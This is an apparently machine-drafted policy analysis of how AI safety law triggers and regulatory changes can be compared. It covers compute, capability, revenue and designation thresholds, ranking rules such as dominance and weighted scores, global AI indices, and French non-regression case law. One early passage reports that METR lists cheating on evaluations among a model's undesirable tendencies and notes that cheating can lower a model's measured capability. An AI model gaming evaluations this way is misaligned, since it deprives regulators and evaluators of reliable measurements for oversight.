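A state could keep a 24-hour trigger but change which models it covers by changing the scoring rule or how the law treats uncertainty. Under METR's usual scoring rule, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol includes 24 hours, so a law covering any model that *might* exceed 24 hours would cover it, but a law requiring the whole interval to be above 24 hours would not.

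METR considers none of the three figures robust. A law that used METR's usual rule would also be less likely to cover a model the more it cheated, because cheating lowers the model's measured time horizon. Yet METR lists cheating among the model's undesirable tendencies. A regulator using this trigger would need some power to cover a model whose results are unreliable.

A capability trigger can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers will have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under new duties. They add that these abilities would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A reviewer comparing two capability triggers should therefore check whether each law requires someone to run the test.

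### Triggers that compare a model with existing tools

Some triggers ask what a model adds to the tools people already have. These loosen as the existing tools improve.

Suppose a law covers any model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure by at least 10 percentage points over existing tools. Those tools give the novice a 5 per cent chance, and a new model gives 20 per cent, so the law covers it. Once that model is on the market, it counts as an existing tool. A later model that gives a 28 per cent chance adds only 8 points, so the law does not cover it, although it is more dangerous. If developers kept adding 8 points at a time, the chance could reach 36 and then 44 per cent without the law covering another model. A law that covered any model giving a novice at least a 15 per cent chance would have covered all of them.

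A relative trigger compares each model with the tools already available, because restricting a model protects nobody if people can get the same help from a search engine. That's a good reason at any one time, but each new model adds to those tools and so raises the bar for the next. A law can avoid this by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date.

California's SB 53 has a partial safeguard of this kind. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that legislators added this exemption late. The exemption applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind the law regulates), so information available only from a rival's chatbot doesn't qualify. This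 clause determines which risks a developer must consider, not which developers the law covers, but a trigger with the same wording would work the same way. Deleting the words about foundation models would be a regression.

### Revenue triggers

A fixed revenue threshold becomes stricter as AI companies grow and prices rise, because more companies cross it. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Illinois law uses the same definition, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027.

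Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $150 million in 2026 and doubles it every year. Its revenue reaches $600 million in 2028, so the heavier duties apply to it from January 2029. If the state then raises the revenue threshold to $1 billion, the developer loses those duties until January 2030, after a year in which its revenue was $1.2 billion. An increase to $546 million would have been just enough to offset three years of inflation at 3 per cent, and the developer would have kept its duties.

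Whether to allow a revenue threshold to rise faster than inflation depends on what the state meant to hold constant. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a state department to advise each year whether the definition still picks out "well-resourced frontier developers". If "well-resourced" is relative to other frontier developers, the threshold could rise as the industry grows, but if it means able to afford the duties, inflation is the better guide.

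Changing the wording around a revenue threshold can also change which developers it covers. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold, so a lab that earns $400 million and belongs to a company earning $10 billion is a large developer. If an amendment removed the reference to affiliates, the lab would no longer have a large developer's heavier duties, even if the threshold stayed the same.

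Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that a model's risk has nothing to do with its developer's revenue, so a model trained by a small start-up is no safer than the same model trained by a large company. It also notes that the threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just its AI revenue. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, though few of them are likely to train a frontier model. The investment firm a16z, which backs AI start-ups, prefers revenue thresholds because those based on compute or training cost can catch small teams, which may also build costly models. That may justify using revenue if the aim is to spare small companies, but it doesn't answer the objection about risk.

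### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers as organisations, regardless of the features of their individual models. Their sample trigger would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A lab that spent $2 billion on this work and had $100 million in revenue would meet this trigger but not California's revenue threshold.

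One reason they give is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Many small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the compute threshold. Another reason is that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would not have to update the trigger as often.

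Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They find it harder to answer the concern that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend much less. They think their approach would still be necessary if that happened but might not be adequate, and they admit they have no very good answer for the models it leaves out.

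Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They argue that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, while developers vary considerably. Li and Chayes (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend designing thresholds around the policy's goals. By that standard, a spending trigger suits duties about security and internal governance, but a law to control dangerous models that anyone can download also needs a trigger based on the model.

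When a state moves from covering models to covering developers, the reviewer should list both the models and the developers covered. The new policy may cover every small model made by a large company but no longer cover a capable model made by a company that spends less.

### Designation triggers

Under a designation trigger, an authority chooses which models the policy covers, so the policy's strength depends on how often the authority uses that power. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. If an authority designated four models one year and none two years later, although four new models met the same criteria, coverage would have fallen without any amendment to the policy.

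The reviewer should list the models the authority has designated separately from those that appear to meet the criteria. Only designated models belong in the coverage set. If a state replaced a compute threshold with designation alone, its coverage set would be empty until the authority designated a model.

In the EU, the evidence that a model has been designated should be the Commission's own decision. A news report could easily confuse a designated model with one that the law presumes to pose systemic risk because it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

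A trigger with no published criteria is even harder to assess. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A reviewer would need official records to confirm this. With those records, the reviewer could list the models the government had stopped, but still could not tell which ones it would stop next.

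### Comparing different kinds of trigger

If a state adds a second trigger to an existing one, the ranking may depend on whether the law joins them with "or" or "and". A law that covers models above a compute threshold or above a capability level is at least as broad as one that uses the compute threshold alone, while a law that requires both is at most as broad. Arnold and Bernardo recommend combining compute with capability, as do Heim and Koessler, who would let capability tests decide which safeguards a model needs. Switching to this arrangement would reduce coverage if the state had previously applied all its duties to every model above its compute threshold, though it might still be a better policy.

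If a state replaces its trigger, the reviewer needs the coverage-set test, which applies both policies to the same models on the same date. When New York replaced its trigger in March 2026, it dropped a $100 million floor on compute cost and adopted California's language, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A start-up that had spent $150 million on compute but earned $20 million would have lost its heavier duties, while a company with $2 billion in revenue that had trained a frontier model for $80 million would have gained them.

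In this invented example, a state replaces a compute threshold with a revenue line.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's revenue last year | Old trigger: above 10^25 FLOP | New trigger: revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Covered | Covered |
| B | 5 × 10^25 | $3 billion | Covered | Covered |
| C | 3 × 10^25 | $80 million | Covered | Not covered |
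| D | 4 × 10^24 | $2 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| E | 10^24 | $900 million | Not covered | Covered |

Suppose the old trigger covers models A, B and C, and the new one covers A, B, D and E. C can help people design pathogens, and anyone can download it. D answers questions for a phone company's customers, and E translates documents. The new trigger covers one more model, but it removes the duties on the most dangerous model and adds duties on two fairly harmless ones. The authority's staff must also divide their time among more models. Each trigger covers something the other leaves out, so the reviewer should record them as not comparable.

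The reviewer then repeats the comparison with a two-year projection, assuming that each developer releases a successor every year trained with three times as much compute. After two years, D's successor reaches 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and meets the old trigger, but E's reaches only 9 × 10^24 and does not. If the revenue of C's developer also triples each year, it reaches $720 million. The new trigger then covers all five successors and the old one only four, so the new trigger is stronger by that date. If its revenue only doubles each year, it reaches $320 million and C's successor remains outside the new trigger.

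The change should count as progress only if the new list includes everything on the old one on both dates and is longer on at least one of them. Without the later date, a state could get credit for a trigger that covers many models now but will soon stop covering them, as a trigger that compares models with existing tools might. The earlier date is needed because a state could otherwise use a hopeful forecast to excuse the loss of C, and people could keep using downloaded copies of C even after its developer came back under the law.

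## Combining the dimensions into one verdict

The reviewer has ranked the two policies on scope, trigger, testing duties and enforcement powers, but a progression rule requires one verdict. The verdict is easy if the new policy is at least as strong on all four. However, a government may extend its law to more developers and cut the fines in the same bill, and the reviewer then needs a rule for weighing the gain against the loss.

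### Dominance

Call the old policy A and the new one B, and write A_i and B_i for their levels on dimension i. B dominates A if

B_i ≥ A_i for every i, and B_i > A_i for at least one i.

This gives four possible verdicts.

| Verdict on the new policy | Condition | Example: change in scope, trigger, testing, enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | B dominates A | 0, +1, +1, 0 |
| Weaker | A dominates B | 0, 0, −1, 0 |
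| Equal | Same level on every dimension | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Not comparable | Each is stronger on something | +1, 0, 0, −1 |

If each policy is stronger on a different part of one dimension, the reviewer can't rank them on that dimension, and the overall verdict must also be "not comparable." New York's amended RAISE Act, for example, gets this verdict despite its weaker testing duties and much smaller fines.

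Dominance requires only the rankings, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether fines matter more than tests. A state also can't get around the dominance requirement through a series of small changes. If B dominates A and C dominates B, then C dominates A, so a state that passes every time ends up with a stronger policy than it started with. But the gain may be tiny. A government that raised its maximum fine from €15 million to €15.1 million and changed nothing else would pass.

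### How often dominance gives no ranking

Suppose a new policy is equally likely to raise, keep or lower each of the four dimensions, independently of the others. There are 3^4 = 81 possible outcomes. No dimension falls in 2^4 = 16 of them, and one of those 16 leaves every dimension unchanged, so the new policy is stronger in 15 outcomes. It is weaker in another 15 and equal in one. In the remaining 50, or 62 per cent, some dimensions rise and others fall, so the two policies are not comparable.

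For n dimensions, the share that dominance leaves unranked is 1 − (2^(n+1) − 1)/3^n.

| Number of dimensions | Share not comparable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 11 | 98% |

The number of items to compare is closer to eleven. Testing duties have four columns, and enforcement powers have five entries, none of which may be weaker in the new policy. Scope and trigger are the other two.

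Most amendments, however, leave most of a law alone. If each of the four dimensions independently had an 80 per cent chance of staying the same, a 10 per cent chance of rising and a 10 per cent chance of falling, only about one in six of the policies that changed anything would be impossible to rank. Real changes are also not independent. A government that wants lighter rules will tend to lower several dimensions together, which makes the new policy clearly weaker.

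Bargaining has the opposite effect. Legislators often accept a new duty in return for a lower fine, or a new federal power in return for displacing state laws, as in the FRONTIER Act. If every gain came with a loss, no policy would ever dominate another. The 62 per cent figure therefore illustrates how quickly the problem grows and is not a forecast.

States can also produce a "not comparable" verdict on purpose. If a government halves its fines and changes nothing else, its new policy will be judged "weaker". If it also requires developers to publish one extra page of information, the verdict becomes "not comparable". A treaty that treated the two verdicts very differently would encourage governments to add token duties like this one.

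### Sen's partial orderings

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) uses incomplete rankings to compare how well people live. He separates the question of which things have value in a person's life from the question of how valuable each one is. Answering the first is enough for what he calls the "dominance partial ordering", in which one life has a higher standard than another if it has more of some valued thing and no less of any other. The ordering is partial because two lives are unranked when each is better in some respect.

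Sen thinks such a ranking can still be very useful, for instance in comparing the very rich with the very poor. He doesn't find it embarrassing when the ranking gives no answer: "There is no great failure in the inability to babble." It is useful to know that people have become better nourished but worse housed, even if nobody can say whether they are better off overall. Similarly, a reviewer who reports "stronger tests, lower fines" gives other governments useful information.

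Sen's approach carries over only to a point, because a treaty body has to decide whether a state kept its promise, whereas an analyst comparing two lives can decline to rank them without consequence. If the treaty body gives no verdict, the state will probably carry on as though it had passed.

Economists also use dominance reasoning in the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. Sen objects to the principle because it counts only people's utility, not because of the dominance reasoning. A critic of a dominance verdict on AI policy should likewise look first at the list of dimensions. If a treaty left enforcement off its list, a state could abolish every fine without affecting the verdict.

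An item that is sometimes good and sometimes bad is harder to judge. Suppose a law requires developers to publish the full results of tests for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can then check the tests, but an attacker may learn which model to use. For mixed cases, Sen suggests looking at what the thing is valued for. The reviewer could replace "publication" with two items and rank each separately. The first would be whether outsiders can check the results, and the second whether the law keeps hazardous details secret.

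### Counting rises and falls

The simplest way to rank more policies is by majority rule, under which a new policy is stronger if more dimensions rise than fall. But a series of replacements can each pass this test and still leave a state with a weaker policy than it started with.

Take three dimensions (scope, testing duties and enforcement powers), each on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Policy | Scope | Testing | Enforcement | Compared with the policy before |
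|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 0 | Scope and testing rise |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 1 | Scope and enforcement rise |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 2 | Testing and enforcement rise |

Each new policy improves two of the three dimensions, so the state reports progress three times. Yet the fourth policy is weaker than the first on all three, because a majority rule ignores the size of each change. Each replacement raises two dimensions by one level and lowers the other, a different one each time, by three, four and then five levels.

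A comparison with the strongest earlier policy would expose the decline.

### A priority order

A treaty could instead rank the dimensions in order of priority. If testing duties rank first, a new policy that increases them is stronger, and one that reduces them is weaker. The reviewer looks at the next dimension only if testing duties stay the same.

A priority order gives a verdict unless the reviewer can't rank the two policies on a dimension that has to decide. Under it, a series of changes that each count as improvements can't lead a state back to its original policy. But any difference on the leading dimension, however small, outweighs all the others. A government could replace the developer's own test with one by an outsider the developer chooses, exempt nearly every developer and abolish fines, and its policy would still count as stronger. Another government could double the number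 of companies it covers and hire a hundred inspectors, yet its policy would count as weaker because it let developers drop one test of little value.

Ranking the dimensions so that no gain on the others can make up for a loss on the first doesn't seem to suit AI safety rules, because a strict test has no effect on models that the law doesn't cover.

### Floors

Under a floor rule, the treaty names some core dimensions, and a new policy fails if any of them falls, whatever rises elsewhere. Dominance is the extreme case, in which every dimension is core and at least one must rise. If only some dimensions are core, the floor doesn't determine how to value gains, so the treaty needs another rule for the remaining dimensions, such as counting how many rise and how many fall.

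If a floor on testing duties had applied to New York, its amended Act would have failed, and the reviewer would not have had to decide whether the new registration office made up for the smaller fines.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses absolute floors in assessing how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. On each of its 22 indicators, a country reaches a tier, from D up to S, by meeting set conditions. For AI laws, Tier A requires at least one kind of AI rule and at least one penalty, investigation or similar action concerning a specific AI product. A country with every kind of rule on the list but no such action stays in Tier B.

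The tiers also show how a policy can be weakened without falling below a fixed minimum. A country needs only one of six kinds of rule to be in Tier A, so it could repeal its obligations for frontier models, keep a rule on labelling AI-generated content and remain in Tier A. The World Internet Conference says that its assessment does not rank countries' governance capacity. The assessment would also be a poor test of progress, because a country's tier changes only when it crosses a boundary. A progression rule should therefore set its floor at the level in the old policy, not at a fixed minimum.

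### Weighted scores

A weighted score multiplies the change on each dimension by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the four dimensions change by −1, 0, +1 and +2 levels. With equal weights of 0.25, the total is +0.5, so the new policy counts as stronger.

People will disagree about the weights, but they may not need to agree exactly. Sen suggests confining weights to ranges, which can be quite wide, and ranking two options only when every set of weights within the ranges gives the same result. Suppose each weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and that the four add up to 1. The worst case for the new policy puts 0.3 on the dimension that fell and only 0.1 on the one that rose by two levels. The other two weights are then 0.3 each, and the total is

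(0.3 × −1) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = +0.2.

The total is positive for every permitted set of weights, so the reviewer can call the policy stronger without choosing among them. If a single weight may reach 0.5, the total can be negative. For example, putting 0.5 on the dimension that fell, 0.3 on the unchanged one and 0.1 on each of the others gives −0.2. The total can turn negative once the upper limit on a single weight passes about 0.37.

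Sen observes that the ordering covers more cases as the ranges of weights narrow. If every change is one level and every weight is between 0.1 and 0.5, only 15 of the 81 outcomes are certain to have a positive total, and dominance already ranks all 15. Lowering the upper limit to 0.4 raises the number to 19, and lowering it to 0.3 raises it to 31.

Somebody still has to choose the ranges. Sen thinks that whether to judge a person's life by that person's own values or by standards common in the society depends on the purpose. A progression rule compares a state only with its own past, which is a reason to use the state's own weights. But a government that could pick new weights each time would pick the ones that made its latest policy look good. It would be safer for the treaty to set the same ranges for every state and keep them fixed between rounds.

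### Why ordinal levels can't be added

Weighted scores are flawed even when people agree on the weights. The levels are only ranks, and adding them together assumes that every step between levels is the same size.

Consider two testing laws with the same technical standard, ranked on the testing scale.

| | Who tests | When | After a bad result | Total with levels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total with levels 0, 1, 2, 5 |
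|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old law | Developer (1) | After release (1) | Must withdraw the model (3) | 5 | 7 |
| New law | Outsider chosen by the developer (2) | Before release (2) | Must reduce the risk (2) | 6 | 6 |

The new law scores higher, 6 to 5, if the levels are numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the old law scores higher, 7 to 6, if the top level is numbered 5 instead. An ordinal scale provides only the order of the levels, which is the same in both numberings, so the reviewer has no basis for preferring either result. Dominance gives "not comparable" with either numbering.

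The example with weights between 0.1 and 0.3 has the same weakness. If the one-level fall were three times as serious as a one-level rise, the −1 would become −3, and the lowest possible total would drop from +0.2 to −0.4 with the same weights.

The dimensions depend on one another, so averaging their scores can mislead even when each is measured well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law covers 70 per cent of dangerous models, its tests catch 60 per cent of those, and developers act on 80 per cent of the warnings. The law then stops 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent, of dangerous models. A new law covers all dangerous models and its tests catch 90 per cent of them, but because enforcement is weak, developers act on only 30 per cent of the warnings. It stops 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent. The new law gives less protection, even though the average of the three figures has risen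 from 70 to 73 per cent.

Hardly any reliable figures like these exist for AI safety rules. If a reviewer had them, it would make sense to compare the harm each policy prevents and ignore levels and weights. Without them, a weighted total can still be useful as a check if the reviewer tries several ways of numbering the levels and several sets of weights, and publishes them all.

### What existing indices measure

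A government whose policy is hard to rank may prefer to cite a published index in which its score rose. Several organisations now score countries on AI policy, but most measure something broader than safety rules for advanced models.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* describes the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries. The index assesses government policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions across five dimensions: AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and trust and safety. If those five counted equally, 15-point rises in both inclusion and labour and skills would more than offset a 20-point fall in trust and safety. The United States scored 53.34 and South Korea 47.69, although South Korea had enacted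 a national AI statute during the period the index covers and the United States had none. Those scores may be fair for responsible AI as a whole, but they don't measure the relative strength of the two countries' safety laws.

Comparing a country's scores across editions is also difficult. ICTworks reports that the first edition sorted 19 themes into the dimensions of human rights, governance and capacities. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Open Call* (2025) promised new dimensions and comparisons over time for the next edition. A change in score could come from the country or from the new structure, so the publisher would have to score both years on the same indicators to tell which.

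The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation, measures how well AI policies agree with democratic values. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) presents CAIDP's latest results, which use 12 metrics to place 90 countries in five tiers. The metrics include endorsing the OECD's AI principles, signing the Council of Europe's AI treaty, public participation and having an independent agency. None of them measures whether developers must test their most capable models. A country could therefore move up the tiers by signing the treaty, even if it also raised its compute threshold tenfold.

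Canada is in CAIDP's top tier even though its main AI bill failed in Parliament, which Rotenberg attributes to other strengths, such as privacy law. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) named South Korea as one of five leaders, but the country is missing from Rotenberg's list of top-tier countries for 2026, the year its AI Basic Act took effect. CAIDP has also revised its metrics between editions. The index does have a minimum requirement, since a country that excludes civil society can't reach the top tier.

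The United States fell to the third tier in 2026, which Rotenberg attributes to its withdrawal from international commitments and the repeal of federal AI policy. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have held up the country's similarly middling position in an annual index. If so, a national government could weaken its own policy and still keep its score because of state laws.

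The AI Regulation Map, which Ria, a software engineer in Chile, introduced in August 2026, scores 196 countries from 1 to 5 on five dimensions and averages three of them into a "maturity index". This average can hide a serious loss: if one of the three scores fell from 4 to 2 while the other two rose from 3 to 4, the index would stay at 3.33. A score of 5 means the level of the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time, so a country's score can drop from one month to the next even if its laws haven't changed. This scale is useful for seeing which countries lead, but not for judging whether a country has made progress. An AI model does the research, and Ria warns that nobody has audited the results.

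The closest match to a progression rule is an academic proposal. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) score a dated collection of official documents, tie each score to a particular provision and record legal force separately from detail. They give equal weight to five categories, only one of which concerns serious AI risks. If that category fell by two levels and three others rose by one level each, the total would rise by 0.2 × (−2 + 3) = 0.2. Because a high total can hide a weak result on safety, they also report each category separately. They say that someone still needs to test how much the results depend on the weights.

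A reviewer can use the records behind these indices to find laws, repeals and enforcement cases that a state left off its form. The scores are less useful, because a higher score on any of the indices doesn't show that a state's safety policy has become stronger.

### What each rule lets through and what it blocks

Some trade-offs are worth making, so a rule can be too strict as well as too lax. To compare the rules, suppose each of the four dimensions is equally likely to fall by two levels, fall by one, stay the same, rise by one or rise by two. That gives 5^4 = 625 possible changes. A change counts as reasonable here if it gains more levels in total than it loses, as 270 of them do.

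| Rule | Reasonable changes it blocks, out of 270 | Other changes it accepts, out of 355 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 190 (70%) | 0 |
| More rises than falls | 42 (16%) | 12 |
| Priority order | 65 (24%) | 107 |
| Floors on two core dimensions, then more rises than falls | 116 (43%) | 6 |
| Weighted score, positive for all weights from 0.1 to 0.3 | 60 (22%) | 0 |

The comparison is biased towards weighted scores, because it defines "reasonable" by adding up levels. It also limits every change to two levels, which makes the majority rule look safer than it is. In the example of four successive policies, the state made its deepest cuts by giving up three or more levels at once. The high figures for dominance and the priority order are more informative. Dominance blocks most changes that involve any trade-off, and a priority order accepts many changes that bring no net gain.

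The rules also differ in the kind of abuse they invite.

| Rule | What a state could get away with | A reasonable reform it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A token increase every few years | Independent tests for every model, with a slightly lower maximum fine |
| More rises than falls | Abolishing all enforcement in return for small gains in scope and testing | A large gain in testing, with small cuts to scope and fines |
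| Priority order, testing first | Exempting most developers after a minor improvement in tests | Many more inspectors and covered companies, with one minor test dropped |
| Floors on trigger and testing | Cutting fines to almost nothing while the core dimensions rise | New inspection powers, with a slightly higher compute threshold |
| Weighted score | Numbering the levels so that its own cuts look small | A two-level gain in testing with a one-level cut in scope |

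Dominance seems the best starting point for a progression rule because it is the only one of these rules that never allows a loss on a listed dimension. If the result is "not comparable", the reviewer should name the dimensions that fell and apply floors to the core ones. Trigger and testing duties are good candidates for the core, since together they determine which models someone has to test. Enforcement also needs at least a minimum, such as keeping one power that can force a developer to act. Otherwise, a state could keep strict duties but have no way to enforce them. Weighted scores can then show how much the verdict depends on the choice of weights, since reviewers will disagree about that choice.

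A policy that meets the floors but is weaker than its predecessor on another dimension should keep the verdict "not comparable", with the losses listed beside it. The state can then argue that it had a good reason for the losses, or that its overall level of protection has not fallen, which is a test some legal systems use.

The treaty shouldn't let a change that strengthens one dimension and weakens another pass without a further check, because a series of such changes can leave the policy weaker overall. Suppose a state moves from level 3 on both testing and enforcement to levels 4 and 1, and later to levels 2 and 2. Neither new policy is comparable with the one it replaces, but the final policy is weaker than the original on both dimensions. To prevent this, the reviewer can also compare each new policy with the last one that clearly counted as progress, and replace that second baseline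 only when a new policy dominates it.

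## Deciding whether a reduction is justified

A state whose new policy is weaker in some respect can argue that protection has not fallen, for instance because the models it exempted from testing are harmless or covered by another law. Or it can admit the loss and argue that it had a good enough reason. Courts and treaty bodies in environmental, social and employment law have judged both defences for years. Their tests differ mainly in how far a government may trade one protection for another and in who must supply the evidence.

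### Raised thresholds in French environmental law

Since 2016, French law has included a principle of non-regression: changes to environmental rules may only improve protection, in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, can annul a minister's decree that breaches this principle. Several of its decisions concern size thresholds below which a project is exempt from environmental checks, so they are the closest legal match to a raised compute threshold.

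| Date of decision | Subject | Old rule | New rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2017 | Motor-racing tracks under 4 hectares, leisure facilities for 1,001 to 5,000 people | Case-by-case examination | No assessment | Annulled |
| 25 September 2019 | Combustion plants of 20 to 50 megawatts | Full authorisation | Simplified registration, unless the prefect requires the full procedure | Upheld |
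| 9 October 2019 | Forest clearing in French Guiana, on land zoned for farming | Examination from 0.5 hectares | Examination from 20 hectares | Upheld |
| 9 October 2019 | Forest clearing in French Guiana, on other land | Examination from 0.5 hectares | Examination from 5 hectares | Annulled |
| 2 March 2026 | Artificial lakes in wetlands | Three conditions for every lake | Conditions only for lakes that take up at least 1 hectare of wetland | Annulled |

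The basic distinction, from the Conseil d'État's *N° 404391* (2017), is between reviewing projects case by case and exempting them completely. Larger tracks and leisure facilities had previously needed an environmental assessment automatically. A new decree had an environmental authority decide case by case whether a project needed one. The court accepted this change because the law still required an assessment of every project likely to have notable effects on the environment. It rejected the complete exemption for smaller projects. A government may exempt a type of project only if its nature, size and location make notable effects unlikely given current knowledge, and even a small track can have such effects near vulnerable soil, animals or plants.

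By the same reasoning, a state could stop requiring tests of every model above 10^25 FLOP and let its regulator examine each model and decide whether to require tests. But the French authority examines every project in the category, whereas a regulator would never examine many of the models if developers didn't have to notify it of them. The change would then amount to an exemption. A reviewer should therefore accept case-by-case examination only if the duty to notify remains.

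Even with that duty, the regulator may hardly ever order a test. The Conseil d'État (2019) faced this problem in the case on combustion plants. Nobody disputed that only 4 of 533 applications for registration had gone through the full procedure in 2017. The court replied that these figures predated the decree and could not prove a regression. They are also ambiguous, since prefects may have been lax or nearly all the projects may have been harmless. For AI, a reviewer could check whether the regulator was lax by commissioning tests of a random sample of the models it had let through.

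The Conseil d'État's *N° 420804* (2019) upheld a fortyfold increase in a threshold and annulled a tenfold one. The fortyfold increase applied only to land that a local or regional plan had zoned for farming, and those plans had already undergone an environmental assessment. The tenfold increase applied to other land, which had no such assessment. The court found that clearing that land could have notable effects on the forest's remarkable biodiversity, even though the forest is vast and much of it is protected.

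An AI regulator could likewise set a higher threshold for fine-tuned versions of a model it has already tested in full. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning can remove safeguards or add abilities, so the original tests would have to cover what the model can do after fine-tuning.

### The wetlands ruling

The Conseil d'État's *Nos 497009, 497839, 497885* (2026) gives the fullest account of how a government can defend a raised threshold. From 2021, anyone who wanted to build a lake in a wetland, other than to help restore it, had to meet three conditions. The project had to serve a major public interest or bring benefits that outweighed those of preserving the wetland, no alternative could be clearly better for the environment, and the builder had to reduce and offset the damage. In July 2024 the minister exempted lakes taking up less than 1 hectare of wetland.

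The court first considered how much the exemption covered. The ministry's inventory showed that most French lakes are smaller than 1 hectare, so a large share of projects could be exempt from the conditions. The court then considered whether small wetlands matter. The ministry didn't dispute that they shelter wildlife, filter water and store carbon, or that 41 per cent of France's most notable wetland sites had deteriorated between 2010 and 2020.

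The minister argued that wetlands were still protected by other rules, including local officials' power to oppose projects, water management plans and the EU's Natura 2000 network of protected sites. The court rejected this because those rules did not cover all the wetlands affected. The rules were also already in force when the ministry wrote the 2021 conditions.

A government that drops a testing duty may similarly say that its product liability law still protects people. If that law was already in force alongside the duty, it doesn't make up for the lost tests, because only a new protection can replace one that was removed.

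The court annulled the exemption because the ministry had shown neither that relaxing the rules would be harmless, based on current scientific knowledge, nor that other rules gave equivalent protection. A state that raises a compute threshold can use both defences, but it has to support them with evidence about the models that the duties no longer cover.

A different French ruling is relevant to any policy that relies on compute alone. The Conseil d'État's *The Government must ensure that all projects having a significant impact* explains that a 2018 decree exempted projects from assessment solely because they were small. The court held that this broke EU law, since a small project's nature or location can still make it seriously harmful, and gave the government nine months to change the rules. A state that raises its compute threshold has a better defence if its regulator can still designate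 a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

### When parliament makes the reduction

The French principle is an ordinary law, so it binds ministers but not parliament. The Conseil d'État's *Environment*, a summary of the wetlands ruling, notes that another law can override the principle. Less than five months after the ruling, parliament passed a farm law that simplifies the technical rules for lakes under 1 hectare in wetlands, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *La loi d'urgence agricole promulguée dans la polémique* (2026). SNPN, a conservation association, complains in its bulletin *BGZH n°39* (2026) that the law bypasses the court's decision. An AI treaty would have to bind the state as a whole, because legislatures write many of developers' duties.

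In 2022, a French bill to speed up renewable energy would have let the government temporarily raise the thresholds for environmental assessment. It also declared that decrees doing so would not breach the non-regression principle, provided the changes ended with a 48-month period of exceptions. *Amendement n° CD126* (Batho, Arrighi and colleagues, 2022) proposed deleting this clause and quoted objections from France's national council for nature protection. The council said the clause was an implicit admission of a regression and would prevent anyone from challenging that regression in court. It also called the time limit artificial, because the installations would stand for decades after the 48 months ended.

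Thierry (2022), in *Amendement n° CD462*, made the same point about the time limit and argued for giving the responsible authorities more resources instead. Both amendments lapsed. Supporters of the bill could fairly have replied that slow permits for wind and solar farms also harm the environment. That may be a good reason to accept a regression, but it doesn't show that there was none. An AI treaty should let a state ask to be excused for a reduction, but not let it declare that it made none.

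The council's objection to the time limit is especially strong for open-weight models, because people could keep using their copies after a suspended testing duty took effect again. A temporary exemption should therefore exclude models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

Parliament faces a looser test from the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws against the constitution. Senators asked it to recognise a constitutional principle of non-regression, but *Decision no. 2020-809 DC of 10 December 2020* (2020) instead allowed parliament to limit the right to a healthy environment for a reason of general interest if the limit is proportionate. The law under review let sugar beet growers use seeds treated with neonicotinoids, a banned family of insecticides. The Conseil accepted that these products harm pollinating insects and birds, but upheld the law because it covered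 one crop, excluded spraying, required ministers to consult a supervisory committee and would end in July 2023.

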